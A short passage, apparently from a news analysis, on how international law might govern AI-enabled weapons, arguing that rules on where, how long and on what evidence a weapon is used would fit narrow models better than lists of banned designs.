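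The conference's president said the work would clarify which weapons international law can prohibit and which it can only regulate. For narrow models, a list of weapons would help little, because a model's error rate can change with the season or the town it is used over, even if the weapon stays the same. Rules on where and how long a force may use a weapon, and on what evidence it needs first, would address this more directly. They would also last longer than rules about particular designs. If drone designs in Ukraine keep changing every six weeks, they will change about 17 times during the experts' two years of work.
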